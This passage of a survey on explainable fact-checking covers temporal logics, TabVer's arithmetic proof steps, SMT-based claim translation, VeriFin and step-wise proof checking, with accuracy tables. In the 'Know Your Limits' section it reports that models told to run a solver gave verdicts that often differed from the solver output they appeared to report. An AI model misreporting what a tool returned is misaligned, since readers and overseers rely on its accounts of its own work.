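This smaller logic is part of one that Pratt-Hartmann (2004) developed for a fragment of English in *Temporal Prepositions and their Logic*. The fragment includes prepositions such as "during", conjunctions that introduce a clause about time, and the words "first" and "last". Checking whether a set of sentences in the fragment is consistent is NEXPTIME-complete, as it is for the numerical syllogistic with transitive verbs. Pratt-Hartmann considers even the smaller logic too complex to use as it stands for marking up events in texts.

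Pratt and Francez (2000) proposed an earlier logic of this kind in *A Decidable Temporal Logic for Temporal Prepositions*. Konur introduced another decidable logic in *An interval logic for natural language semantics*, because most existing ones could not express the meanings of many sentences about time. These results show that reasoning with temporal prepositions can be decidable, but a system still has to translate each sentence correctly before it can use such a logic.

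### When the claim doesn't specify a period

All these methods require the periods a sentence is about to be identified, and many ordinary claims don't specify them. Kekatos and colleagues give the example "unemployment is falling". Suppose the rate was 5.0% in January, 5.6% in June and 5.4% in July. Unemployment fell between June and July but rose between January and July, so the verdict depends on the period the speaker had in mind. It may also depend on the version of the data, because statistical offices revise their figures.

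Kekatos and colleagues surveyed formal methods in fact-checking and found no accepted formalism for the temporal scope of a natural-language claim, meaning the period the claim covers and the version of the data it should be judged against. Existing methods can attach a period of validity to a stated fact, such as the years in which someone held an office, but they don't determine which period a speaker meant. Some fact-checking tools rewrite a claim so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing a pronoun with a name, but this doesn't supply a missing period either.

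Kekatos and colleagues propose a language for specifying a claim's scope, which would record its period and data version along with its quantifier, population and measure. Someone would still have to choose these values, and people could reasonably disagree about them.

In a natural logic proof, the network chooses the time period when it assigns a relation. If it pairs "is falling" with the change since June, it can assign forward entailment, and the proof ends in "supported". If it pairs the same phrase with the change since January, it can assign alternation, and the proof ends in "refuted". Both proofs follow the rules of the calculus, but neither shows why the network chose that period.

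## Can arithmetic be added and the proof remain an explanation?

Natural logic has no arithmetic, but a system can do a calculation separately and put the result into the proof as if it were a phrase from the evidence. Rami Aly and Andreas Vlachos, two of the developers of QA-NatVer, took this approach in *TabVer* (2024). Their system checks claims against tables, and the number in a claim often has to be counted or added up because no cell contains it. They kept the verdict automaton unchanged but added both proof steps that contain the result of a calculation and a way to relate numbers to each other.

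### Reading a number as a set

The seven relations hold between sets, so "2 goals" has to stand for a set before a proof can use it. Suppose the claim is that a player scored 2 goals, and the evidence is that the player scored 5. If "2 goals" means at least 2, the relation is forward entailment and the evidence supports the claim. If it means exactly 2, the relation is alternation and the evidence refutes the claim. MacCartney pointed out this problem in 2009, but NatLog did not address it.

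Aly and Vlachos follow linguistic research in reading a number as exact in an upward context, which is the usual case, and as "at least" in a downward context. For example, "Everybody who scored 2 goals received a bonus" suggests that players with 5 goals received one too, so it entails "Everybody who scored 5 goals received a bonus". Ordinary projection would turn the alternation between 2 and 5 into cover and miss this inference. The projection rule for numbers gives forward entailment if the claim has the larger number and reverse entailment if it has the smaller one.

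A number can also be approximate. "About a hundred goals" covers 99 and 101, so evidence of 99 goals entails it. People also round without using a word like "about". The linguist Peter Lasersohn used the term "pragmatic halo" for the range of values that can pass for a number in a given context. The halo of 100 is larger than that of 101 because 100 is a round number. Readers are more likely to accept "100 goals" for a player who scored 101 than "101 goals" for one who scored 100. They may accept "100 goals" for 101 on social media but not in a scientific article.

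| Reading | Evidence | Claim | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 5 goals | 2 goals | alternation |
| at least (downward context) | everybody who scored 2 goals | everybody who scored 5 goals | forward entailment |
| at least (downward context) | everybody who scored 5 goals | everybody who scored 2 goals | reverse entailment |
| approximate, with "about" | 99 goals | about a hundred goals | forward entailment |
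| approximate, round number | 101 goals | 100 goals | forward entailment |
| exact, where precision matters | 101 goals | 100 goals | alternation |

Aly and Vlachos used these definitions to write the training proofs, but TabVer doesn't apply them as fixed rules. A language model learns from 64 training claims how to choose the relation between two numbers, including how much rounding to allow.

### From the table to a proof step

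The claim "In 2018, Ortegal had three municipalities and a population larger than 12,000" needs two calculations. The table lists the population of each municipality but contains neither the number of municipalities nor the total population. TabVer checks "larger than 12,000" as follows:

1. A language model selects this phrase from the claim and writes a question about it: "What is the total population of Ortegal in 2018?" The program only lets it select words that appear in the claim.
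2. Another model writes out the relevant cells as a sentence. Cariño had 3,945 inhabitants, Cerdido 1,126, Mañón 1,363 and Ortigueira 5,804. The program blocks any number that isn't in the table.
3. The same model writes the calculation. It has to start with a word that stands for a permitted function, in this case "Adding", and continues with 3,945 + 1,126 + 1,363 + 5,804 = 12,238.
4. The program turns the result into the expression "SUM 12,238".
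5. A third model pairs "larger than 12,000" with "SUM 12,238" and chooses forward entailment, because 12,238 is one of the numbers larger than 12,000.

The permitted functions are count, sum, difference, average, minimum, maximum and comparison, along with copying a cell when no calculation is needed. If the table has nothing relevant to a question, the system assigns independence and the proof ends in "not enough information".

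The expression includes the name of the function because the same number can mean different things. For example, 5 could be a count of five municipalities or a comparison meaning five more of something. Comparisons also keep their sign, which shows whether the first quantity is larger or smaller. In one *TabVer* example, the claim is that Mike Huckabee won eight fewer delegates than John McCain in Washington's 2008 Republican primary. The table gives them 8 and 16 delegates, so the system calculates 8 − 16 = −8 and marks "COMP -8" as equivalent to "eight fewer delegates than John McCain".

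Functions can also be nested, as when a claim compares two totals. The expression then names only the outer function, so the proof step would show the comparison but not the additions that produced the totals.

### Splitting the claim into statements

Before any of this, a language model splits the claim into separate statements, two for the Ortegal claim. TabVer then writes a proof for each statement.

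| Claim phrase | Evidence or result | Relation | State after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2018 | 2018 | equivalence | supported |
| Ortegal | Ortegal | equivalence | supported |
| had three municipalities | COUNT 4 | alternation | refuted |

| Claim phrase | Evidence or result | Relation | State after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2018 | 2018 | equivalence | supported |
| Ortegal | Ortegal | equivalence | supported |
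| had a population larger than 12,000 | SUM 12,238 | forward entailment | supported |

A fixed rule then combines the verdicts. The claim is supported if every statement is supported, and refuted if any statement is refuted. Otherwise, the verdict is "not enough information". The Ortegal claim is therefore refuted whichever of its two parts comes first, which a single proof can't guarantee.

The same rule handles claims with two separate errors. If a claim calls *The Trial* a short story by Thomas Mann, each error refutes its own statement, and the errors can no longer cancel out. Aly and Vlachos also split claims for a practical reason. The annotators of their dataset only had to provide enough evidence to justify the verdict. The tables for a refuted claim may therefore contain nothing about its true parts, and a single proof would often end in "not enough information".

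The rule assumes that the statements are joined by "and". If the model split "Ortegal had three or four municipalities" into two statements, one of them would be false, and the rule would refute a true claim.

Splitting can also lose part of a claim. In another example from *TabVer*, the claim is that Asiacom Philippine, Inc. is the major shareholder of Globe Telecom, with 50.85% of its shares. The model's second statement was "Asiacom Philippine, Inc. has 50.85% of total shares", which leaves out Globe Telecom. A table showing that Asiacom held 50.85% of some other company would also support this statement. Each proof has to cover every word of its own statement, but nothing guarantees that the statements together cover the original claim.

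### Accuracy on tables

Aly and Vlachos tested TabVer on 2,011 claims from FEVEROUS, a dataset of complex claims whose evidence includes Wikipedia tables, many with irregular structures. TabVer and the systems it was compared with all received the correct tables, so the test didn't measure how well they could find evidence. All the systems learned from the same 64 claims, and the researchers also wrote calculations and proofs for these claims by hand to train TabVer.

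The strongest classifier in the comparison was MistralOrca-7B, the same seven-billion-parameter language model that TabVer uses to split claims, generate questions and answer them. Binder, which was also compared with TabVer, uses a language model to translate the claim into a query in SQL, the standard database language, then runs it on the table. In this test, Binder also used MistralOrca-7B.

| System | All claims | Claims that need numerical reasoning |
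|---|---|---|
| TabVer | 71.4% | 70.1% |
| MistralOrca-7B classifier | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| Binder | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| QA-NatVer | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| always answering "refuted" | 61.7% | 64.8% |

The last row matters because most of the claims are false. On the 521 numerical claims, Binder and the classifier did slightly worse than a system that ignored the evidence and always answered "refuted", while TabVer did 5.3 points better than that system. TabVer's lead was larger on a measure that weights the three verdicts equally, where it scored 51.0 and the classifier scored 45.4. TAPAS, an older model for tables, reached 73.0% accuracy after training on 18,836 claims. TabVer came within two points of that with a tiny fraction of the data.

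The systems were closer on TabFact, a dataset with regular tables and only two verdicts, supported and not supported. Without further training, TabVer scored 65.6% and Binder 65.1%. Binder did better on simple claims (76.9% to 72.6%) and TabVer on complex ones (62.1% to 59.1%). Both were far behind TAPAS, which reached 82.1% when trained on TabFact's 92,283 claims.

Aly and Vlachos removed parts of the system to find out which ones contributed to its accuracy on FEVEROUS. The resulting figures come from a single run, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

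| Version of TabVer | All claims | Numerical claims |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 72.0% | 71.4% |
| without constraints on what the model may write | 69.2% | 66.2% |
| also without calculations | 66.1% | 61.0% |
| also without writing out the relevant cells | 60.9% | 59.9% |
| complete except for splitting claims | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| without any of these parts | 44.6% | 43.0% |

Accuracy on numerical claims fell by more than ten points without the calculations and the constraints, which allow a model to use only numbers from the table and functions from the list. Each accounted for about half of the drop, so the calculations improved accuracy little more than the constraints did. Splitting claims, which involves no arithmetic, added almost eight points on the same claims.

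### What happens when a number changes

A system that reads numbers exactly should change its verdict when a number in a true claim changes. Aly and Vlachos took 91 supported claims that contain numbers other than dates and made 17 altered versions of each. They measured how often a system that had correctly answered "supported" for the original claim gave the same answer for an altered version.

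| Change to the number | Classifier | Binder | TabVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| add 1 | 63.4% | 57.7% | 36.3% |
| add or subtract 2% | 42.7% | 38.4% | 29.1% |
| add or subtract 10% | 37.8% | 38.4% | 26.3% |
| add or subtract 25% | 31.7% | 51.9% | 23.6% |
| round | 33.3% | 47.4% | 30.3% |
| round and add "about" or a similar word | 40.6% | 56.4% | 57.0% |
| add "at most" or "at least", making the claim false | 32.9% | 53.8% | 31.8% |
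| add "at most" or "at least", keeping the claim true | 37.8% | 78.8% | 49.1% |

Under the FEVEROUS guidelines, a number without a word like "about" has to match the evidence exactly. TabVer was the strictest of the three systems with such numbers, and it was much more tolerant when the claim contained "about". Aly and Vlachos conclude that TabVer has learned a more nuanced reading of numbers than the classifier has.

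TabVer was still far from handling numbers exactly. Increasing the number in a claim by 1 left more than a third of its "supported" verdicts unchanged, and changing it by 25% left almost a quarter unchanged. Some of these verdicts may be right, since a figure of 12,238 supports "more than 12,001" as well as "more than 12,000". But a program that compared the numbers by a fixed rule would catch every mismatch where the number had no qualifier such as "more than". TabVer also changed about half of its correct verdicts when a correct "at most" or "at least" kept the claim true.

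Binder kept more of its "supported" verdicts in most rows, whether the altered claim was true or false. Aly and Vlachos attribute this to its voting among several queries, which favours "supported". But Binder distinguished correct from incorrect uses of "at most" and "at least" by 25 points, compared with about 17 for TabVer and 5 for the classifier.

### Choosing the right function

A correct sum does not help to check a claim that requires a count. Aly and Vlachos annotated 160 FEVEROUS claims with the functions needed to check them, and compared these with the functions the systems used. Some claims needed more than one function, so the annotations contain 193 function uses in total.

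| Function | Times needed | TabVer correct | Binder correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| copying a cell | 143 | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| count | 28 | 46.4% | 85.7% |
| comparison | 12 | 25.0% | 0% |
| difference | 6 | 16.6% | 0% |
| minimum or maximum | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| sum | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| all | 193 | 76.0% | 76.5% |

The overall score of 76.0% is high because in most cases the function only copies a cell. Other functions were needed 50 times, and judging by the percentages, TabVer chose the right one 18 times and Binder 25 times. Most of the categories are too small for firm conclusions. Only one claim in the sample needs a sum, as the claim about Ortegal's population does.

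TabVer's accuracy on numerical claims was nevertheless 70.1%, so it must sometimes have reached the right verdict with the wrong calculation. This can easily happen when a claim is false, because a wrong number will usually refute it too. If the system had counted five municipalities in Ortegal instead of four, or had copied a population figure, the result would still have contradicted the "three" in the claim. Almost two-thirds of the numerical claims are false. A true claim is a stronger test, because a wrong calculation will rarely produce the exact number in the claim.

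### Proofs compared with database queries

Binder's query also faithfully explains the step it covers, because running it produces the verdict. Aly and Vlachos give three reasons to prefer a natural logic proof.

A proof compares the wording of the claim and the evidence directly. The claim about Globe Telecom misspells the shareholder as "Asiacom Philippine, Inc.", while the table has "Asiacom Philippines, Inc." Binder's query searched for the claim's exact spelling, so Binder refuted a true claim. TabVer marked the two names as equivalent and supported the claim. Aly and Vlachos acknowledge that a better translation could have corrected the spelling in the query. But the reader would then have seen only the corrected name, whereas the proof shows both spellings and the decision to treat them as the same.

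A query can also leave out part of the claim. Binder's query about Asiacom didn't mention Globe Telecom, so it could have returned the same answer for a table about another company. TabVer's proof of the first statement includes "of Globe Telecom", but the split had already removed the name from the second.

The remaining reason is that a query has no natural way to return "not enough information". When a query failed to run on the table, the researchers counted that as this verdict. They consider the signal unreliable because models learn to write queries that run.

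Queries, however, make the arithmetic more reliable. In Binder, the database software does the calculation, so the result is correct for the query as written. In TabVer, a language model writes the result, and no separate program checks it. A simple calculator in the third stage of the Ortegal example would remove this source of error without changing the proof.

The comparison may also have put Binder at a disadvantage. The original version used a much larger proprietary model, and its usual 18 examples often made MistralOrca-7B return empty answers, so Aly and Vlachos used only four. Binder also treats the first row of a table as its header, which suits TabFact but not many of the tables in FEVEROUS. The results favour TabVer when both systems use a small model and the tables are irregular, but they don't show which approach would do better with the much stronger models of late 2026.

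### What a reader can check

TabVer writes out the municipalities, their populations and the sum, whereas an ordinary natural logic proof would leave the addition inside the network. A reader with the table can check that no municipality is missing, that the figures are from 2018, and that they add up to 12,238.

Checking the cells is worthwhile because a system can reach the correct verdict using the wrong ones. *Table-Text Alignment* (2025), a study of claims about tables in scientific papers, found that language models often gave the right verdict but selected the wrong cells. TabVer's constraint prevents the model from inventing a number, but the model can still take one from the wrong row or year.

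The proof doesn't explain why the model generated this question, chose these cells or picked addition. A model could have generated a question about the population of the largest municipality, found 5,804 and refuted the same statement. Every step after the question could still be correct. A reader would have to notice that the question was wrong, which is easy for Ortegal's population but harder when a claim doesn't specify the period it covers.

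A neural network also still chooses the relation. The step from 12,238 to "larger than 12,000" only requires comparing two numbers, which a program could do, but TabVer leaves it to the model. As with QA-NatVer, the reader also sees only the one proof selected from several candidates.

Aly and Vlachos similarly say that the calculations and the splitting of claims appear explicitly in their proofs, while the choice of relations is latent, so the proofs "do not fully explain the production of the proof". They did not test the proofs on people, so it is unknown whether readers notice a missing cell or a wrong function. They list the proofs' usefulness in decision-making as future work.

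### Percentages, dates and intervals

TabVer's functions cover most of the simple calculations that natural logic lacks. By nesting them, it could also check whether more than half of a group has some property: it would count the members with and without the property and compare the counts. But TabVer has no division function, so it can't calculate that a theatre that sold 30 of its 40 seats sold 75% of them.

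The list also has no functions for dates or intervals. Years are numbers, so the system could in principle compare 1836 with 1837 or subtract 1945 from 1976. This doesn't work for full dates, because the number of days between 28 February and 3 March depends on the year. Each function returns a single number, so none can return an interval such as 1945 to 1976, which needs two. Nor can any function determine whether one interval contains or overlaps another.

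In the Ortegal proofs, TabVer matches "In 2018" as a phrase and does not reason about it as a time. It generates no separate question about the date, and Aly and Vlachos assume that the extracted evidence will cover it. This works when the claim and the table give the same year. A claim about "the late 2010s" would again depend on the network's prediction.

A designer could add division and date functions in the same way as the existing functions. The proof step would then show, for example, whether two periods overlap. But TabVer already chooses the wrong function for most claims that need a calculation, and these additions would give it more functions to choose from.

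### Work since 2024

No published system seems to have extended TabVer's proofs. Later research on tables has cited the work on natural logic but used other methods. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026), which cites TabVer, studies how to improve the instructions given to a language model. *CRAFT* (2026), which cites QA-NatVer, uses several cooperating language-model agents and tests them on TabFact. *RePanda* (2025) translates claims into queries for pandas, a software library for working with tables, so it runs a program, as Binder does.

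Vlachos has continued to work on numbers and time with Marek Strong, the lead developer of Zero-NatVer. *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) collects 304 real claims, drawn from 41 fact-checking organisations, that have to be checked against time series (tables of values over time). Checking them requires both the arithmetic that TabVer added and the reasoning about periods that it lacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, reached 63.37% accuracy on the verdicts, but its written justifications scored only 48.63.

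## Does translating claims into a richer formal language explain more?

TabVer adds arithmetic to natural logic by putting the result of a calculation into a proof step. Formal translation instead turns the claim and the evidence into formulas, a database query or a program, which separate software then executes. Formulas can express sums, counts and dates that natural logic's seven relations can't. Another program can check the result, but it checks only a proof about the formulas, which a language model writes in most recent systems.

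Several of these systems use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which applies the rules of logic and arithmetic to look for values that satisfy every condition in a list.

### A claim about inflation

Kekatos and colleagues suggest an SMT solver for the claim that inflation fell by more than three points between the first and third quarters. Suppose the published rates are 8.4% and 5.2%. The translation needs two numbers, q1 and q3:

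- Evidence: q1 = 8.4 and q3 = 5.2
- Claim: q1 − q3 > 3

Natural logic has no way to calculate this difference.

The solver runs twice, and the two results determine the verdict. It first looks for values that make the evidence true and the claim false. There are none, because 8.4 − 5.2 is 3.2, so the evidence entails the claim. It then looks for values that make both true, to check whether the evidence contradicts the claim.

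| Evidence | Can the claim be true? | Can the claim be false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 = 8.4, q3 = 5.2 | yes | no | supported |
| q1 = 8.4, q3 = 6.0 | no | yes | refuted |
| q1 = 8.4 | yes, if q3 = 5 | yes, if q3 = 6 | not enough information |
| q1 = 8.4, q1 = 4.8, q3 = 5.2 | no | no | none, because the evidence contradicts itself |

When suitable values exist, the solver returns an example. In the third row, the two examples show that the verdict depends on the missing rate for the third quarter. When no suitable values exist, the solver can return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the conditions that cannot all be true together. In the second row, the core consists of the two rates and the claim.

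The solver can also search for a reading that makes the claim true. Suppose inflation excluding food and energy fell only from 6.1% to 4.6%. If the translation leaves the choice of measure open, the solver returns the overall rate. If the claim were that inflation fell by more than four points, the solver would prove that neither measure makes it true. Kekatos and colleagues describe the output for such claims as either a scope that makes the claim true or a proof that none exists. But finding such a scope doesn't show that the speaker meant it.

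### Counting on tables and graphs

An earlier system, described in *Logical Inference for Counting on Semi-structured Tables* (Kurosawa and Yanaka, 2022), checks sentences against Wikipedia infoboxes, the small tables that summarise an article. It turns the infobox into a list of things and their properties, and uses a grammar-based parser rather than a language model to turn the sentence into a formula. It then determines whether the formula is true of the list, a method called model checking.

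The formulas express small numbers in the usual way for first-order logic:

- "At least two books" becomes ∃x ∃y (book(x) ∧ book(y) ∧ x ≠ y), which means that there are two different things that are both books.
- "Less than two books" becomes ∀x ∀y ((book(x) ∧ book(y)) → x = y), which means that any two things that are both books are the same thing.

The formula for "twice" counts events instead of things. Kurosawa and Yanaka added 251 entries to the parser's dictionary for such expressions. One test sentence is that Karachi has a half dozen districts, which the table entails because the infobox lists six.

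Kurosawa and Yanaka report that their system handled these claims more robustly than neural models did. However, model checking treats the table as complete. If an infobox listed only some of the districts, the system would wrongly refute a claim that gave the true number. To match "wife" in a sentence with "spouse" in the table, the system looks up how related the two words are in a database and treats them as equivalent if the score exceeds 0.5. Related words don't always mean the same thing, so this step can introduce errors before the logic begins.

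Hao and Wu (2026), in *Extending First-Order Logic for Factual Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, added comparisons and counting quantifiers to first-order logic for use with knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between named things. They built a dataset of 43,821 claims, each paired with a formula, and a program that executes such formulas. Their method achieved the best results on the dataset, while earlier methods did worse on claims that required comparison or counting. The paired formulas also let researchers check a translation separately from the verdict, which FEVER's labels alone don't allow.

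### A valid proof of the wrong claim

A solver's guarantee covers only the formula it receives. If the formula doesn't mean the same thing as the original sentence, the solver can return a valid proof of a different claim. Kekatos and colleagues call this a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because it holds up under scrutiny that a bare prediction would not.

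A small translation error can lead the solver to prove a false claim, as the inflation example shows. Suppose the rate fell from 8.4% to 7.9%. That is only half a point, so the claim is false. But a model that mistranslates points as per cent might write the claim as (q1 − q3) / q1 > 0.03. The rate fell by about 6% of its original value, so the solver would prove this formula and the system would mark the claim as supported. The arithmetic is correct, so a reader who checked only the proof would find no mistake.

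*NL2Logic* (2026), a translation system by Putra, Basuki and colleagues, made errors of this kind with "not". Its parser sometimes translated "Alice is not a student and does not like coffee" as "not (Alice is a student and likes coffee)", which is true even if Alice is a student, as long as she doesn't like coffee.

A diagram in their paper seems to contain another example. In the sentence, Rina is either a student who doesn't know that caffeine is a drug or a non-student who does. In the formula printed with it, she is either a student who knows or a non-student who doesn't, so the formula is true exactly when the sentence is false. This may only be a printing error, but a solver would process the formula like any other.

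Mistranslating the evidence can do even more damage. If the translated evidence contradicts itself, every claim follows from it, as Putra and colleagues warn. The fourth row of the inflation table shows why a system has to run both checks. If the system had run only the first, it would have found no way for the claim to be false and returned "supported".

A correct translation can still leave readers with a false belief. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that systems that only check whether a claim follows from true premises will miss misleading claims, because people routinely draw conclusions that don't strictly follow. For example, someone who reads that inflation fell by more than three points may conclude that prices fell, when they only rose more slowly. Natural logic has the same limit, because it also checks only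 what follows from the evidence.

### How often translations go wrong

The most direct measurements come from *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), which gave five language models pairs of sentences based on real non-disclosure agreements. The models had to translate each pair into first-order logic and write code for Z3, an SMT solver, to determine whether the first sentence entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. If the code failed to run, the model had three chances to fix it.

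Each model also produced its own verdict from the formulas. The prompt included an instruction to run the solver for this verdict, but the model had only the text of the formulas.

| Model | Wrong verdicts from the solver | Code still unusable after three fixes | Wrong verdicts from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.5% | 0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.7% | 6.1% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.7% | 15.6% | 30.9% |
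| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.7% | 23.6% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% | 28.7% | 41.4% |

The solver applies the rules of logic correctly, so its wrong verdicts come from errors in the formulas or the code. Code that doesn't run is easy to notice, but Claude's code always ran in the end, and a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong.

Some translations contained invented premises. For example, one contract clause requires a party to return all materials on request, but the model's translation added conditions about permissions and about obligations that outlast the agreement. Other translations lacked a premise that a lawyer would take for granted, so the solver couldn't reach a conclusion.

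People also disagree about which unstated premises to allow. One clause limits the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed. It entails a limit to purposes "stated in the Agreement" only if the agreement states that purpose. Wang and colleagues relabelled the dataset by strict logic and changed 71 examples from entailment to neutral. Their two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels.

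The models' own verdicts were more accurate than the solver's, but many differed from the solver output that readers would have taken them to be. When the researchers ran the code, the solver's verdict differed from the one the model had reported in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% excluding cases where the code was unusable). To prevent this, a system has to run the solver itself and take the verdict from its output, as fact-checking systems do with the verdict automaton.

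*NL2Logic* shows that a formula can be well formed and still be wrong. The system splits a sentence at its outermost "and", "or", "not" or quantifier, then splits the parts in the same way until only simple statements remain. A fixed program assembles the result into code for the solver. The system was tested with 13 small models of up to 27 billion parameters. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, 66% to 99% of the translated sentences had valid syntax. At least 80% did on LogicNLI, which has simpler sentences.

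*NL2Logic*'s verdicts were right 26% to 40% of the time on FOLIO and 33% to 41% on LogicNLI, close to what guessing among three answers would give. With the largest model on FOLIO, an older method that constrains the model's output to a grammar was right 61% of the time, compared with 40% for *NL2Logic*, even though it produced valid syntax less often (81% against 99%). Putra and colleagues suggest that splitting a sentence too finely can hurt when its structure doesn't fit *NL2Logic*'s top-down approach.

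Both studies infer translation errors from wrong verdicts, so they miss mistranslations that still lead to the right verdict. Neither tested claims from fact-checking. Kekatos and colleagues found no study of mistranslation in fact-checking up to August 2026, and propose repeating the contract study on a dataset of real claims and on FEVEROUS, the dataset used to test TabVer. The nearest evidence comes from Feng and Bikakis's system for natural language inference, whose formulas often lost or distorted meaning. Newer models may well translate better, since the strongest model in the contract study made far fewer errors than the others.

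### VeriFin and the choice of formula

Leaving less for the model to decide can reduce mistranslation. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a system that checks a language model's answers to numerical questions about company accounts. American companies file their accounts with machine-readable labels that give each figure's meaning, period and unit. The system uses these labels to find the numbers it needs.

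One question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year. VeriFin checks an answer as follows:

1. A language model proposes a plan, which names the figures needed, their period and unit, and the formula. Here the formula adds research costs to selling and administrative costs.
2. A program looks up each figure in the filing by its label. It finds $34,550 million and $27,601 million.
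3. The program accepts the formula only if it comes from the question, the filing or a list of standard financial definitions. The answer under test plays no part in this choice.
4. Z3 checks whether the sum, 62,151, matches the answer to within half a million dollars, which allows for rounding.

If the answer were 57,467, the total for the previous year, the conditions would conflict, and VeriFin would reject the answer. The unsatisfiable core would contain the figures, the formula and the answer that can't all be right. If VeriFin can't find a figure or an authorised formula, it gives no verdict.

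Hall and colleagues tested the system on 600 questions they built from company filings and on questions from two existing datasets. The table shows the results for answers by Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Dataset | Questions | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (their own) | 600 | 455 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| FinanceBench | 67 | 28 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
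| TAT-DQA | 403 | 244 | 0 | 55 | 80 |

Of the answers to the 600 questions, 92 were incorrect. VeriFin accepted none of these, while four other methods accepted between 6 and all 92. VeriFin also accepted no answer known to be incorrect from the five other models Hall and colleagues tested. Kekatos and colleagues' survey gives 600 as the number of incorrect claims, but that is the number of questions.

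When GPT-5.5 answered the 600 questions, two of the comparison methods also accepted no incorrect answers, and a language model acting as judge accepted only one. On TAT-DQA, however, the judge accepted 31 incorrect answers from GPT-5.5, while VeriFin accepted none.

VeriFin still misread some questions, but the errors mostly led it to reject correct answers. In one case, it checked a correct figure for 2025 against the accounts for 2026. In another, it treated the net value of a company's property as the value before depreciation and subtracted depreciation again. Such mistakes rarely lead to accepting a wrong answer, because the wrong formula would have to produce the same number as the wrong answer.

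Many ordinary claims don't have this protection. "Inflation fell by more than three points" is true of a wide range of figures, so a system that took the rates from the wrong year could easily support it by accident. VeriFin also had favourable conditions. Its own dataset consists of calculations declared in the filings, and VeriFin takes some of its formulas from those declared calculations. Of the 59 financial measures it defines, 19 are specific to FinanceBench. Few other subjects have data with such precise labels. On TAT-DQA, VeriFin gave no verdict for a fifth of the questions.

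### Checking individual steps

If a system translates a whole problem at once, one bad formula can spoil the entire proof. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) limits the damage by translating one step at a time. A language model first writes a proof in ordinary sentences, listing which premises or earlier steps each new step relies on, and gives a verdict of true, false or uncertain. The system then translates each step with only the statements it relies on, and a theorem prover checks whether the step follows from them.

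If the model answered true or false, the system keeps that answer, even if the prover accepted none of the steps. If the model answered uncertain, the prover tries to prove the conclusion, and then its negation, from the premises and the accepted steps. If either attempt succeeds, the system changes the verdict accordingly.

Canoğlu and Qara tested this with five recent models on four sets of logic problems. The table gives the average accuracy.

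| Dataset | Whole problem translated | Model reasons in text | Steps checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 77.5% | 80.9% | 88.4% |
| ProverQA | 71.5% | 65.0% | 78.8% |
| ProofWriter | 97.2% | 87.0% | 96.8% |
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |

The method helped most on the two harder datasets. Across all 4,085 runs, the prover corrected 326 wrong verdicts and made 19 correct ones wrong. The models often answered "uncertain" after finding most of a proof, which the prover could then complete.

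But most of the verdicts are the model's own. The prover changed 6.9% of them on FOLIO and 19.4% on ProverQA. For a changed verdict, the formal proof shows what the system computed it from. A true or false verdict that came from the model has no such proof, and the steps the prover accepted only show that parts of the written argument hold up. Canoğlu and Qara don't assume that these steps reflect the model's actual reasoning. They also point out that the prover certifies each step only as translated.

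*NSF-CoT* (2026) describes another system that checks written reasoning step by step, for questions about a given text. The system translates the facts and each step into simple logical statements, then checks them with an SMT solver and a language model that judges entailment. A formal check doesn't show whether the model being checked used the facts that justify its step, so the system also estimates which facts that model relied on by testing the effect of changing them. However, a step that passes on the language model's judgement doesn't have the solver's guarantee.

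### The two formats compared

Natural logic and formal translation both rely on a language model to interpret the claim, but the model's judgements appear in different places.

| | Natural logic proof | Formal translation |
|---|---|---|
| What it can express | containment, exclusion and negation | also arithmetic, counting, dates and several premises |
| Whether it must cover the whole claim | yes, if the system has to copy every word | no |
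| Who can read it | most people can follow the phrase pairs, though not always the relations | people who know the notation, or anyone if it is simple arithmetic |
| Where errors hide | in the choice of each relation | in the translation |

Formal translation can express far more than natural logic, but it needs explicit premises for relations that natural logic gets from the meanings of words. Putra and colleagues give the example of "John is the father of Alice" and "John is the parent of Alice". *NL2Logic* translates the sentences separately, producing two unrelated relations, "father" and "parent", so the solver can't derive the second sentence from the first unless someone adds the rule that every father is a parent. A natural logic proof records the same fact in a single step, as forward entailment.

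Natural logic's clearest advantage is coverage. ProoFVer's proofs have to include every word of the claim, but a formula can leave words out, as Binder's query did with a company's name. In one *NL2Logic* diagram, the sentence "All people who regularly drink coffee are dependent on caffeine" becomes ∀x (Drink(x) → Dependent(x)), which omits the words "regularly", "coffee" and "caffeine". This is harmless if "Drink" always stands for regularly drinking coffee. But if the system also translated "Tom drinks water" as Drink(Tom), the solver would prove that Tom is dependent on caffeine. A system could prevent some of these errors by requiring each phrase of the claim to match a part of the formula.

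How readable a formal proof is depends on the claim. Anyone can check that 8.4 − 5.2 is more than 3, which is easier than judging whether an unexplained "forward entailment" between two numerical phrases is right. A page of solver code with nested quantifiers is much harder to follow. Kekatos and colleagues list how readers and fact-checkers interpret formal guarantees as an open problem, whereas researchers have at least tested natural logic proofs on people.

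The strongest argument for formal translation is that once the reader has checked that the formula matches the sentence, no further judgement by the network can affect the verdict. In a natural logic proof, the network can make a mistake at every step, though the reader sees the two phrases next to each relation and can question it. The argument for translation applies best to claims like the one about inflation, where the translation takes one line and the difficulty lies in the calculation. If the difficulty lies in the wording, as with "mistakenly attributed", the translation already contains the judgement the reader needs to check, and a natural logic proof at least keeps the original words in view.

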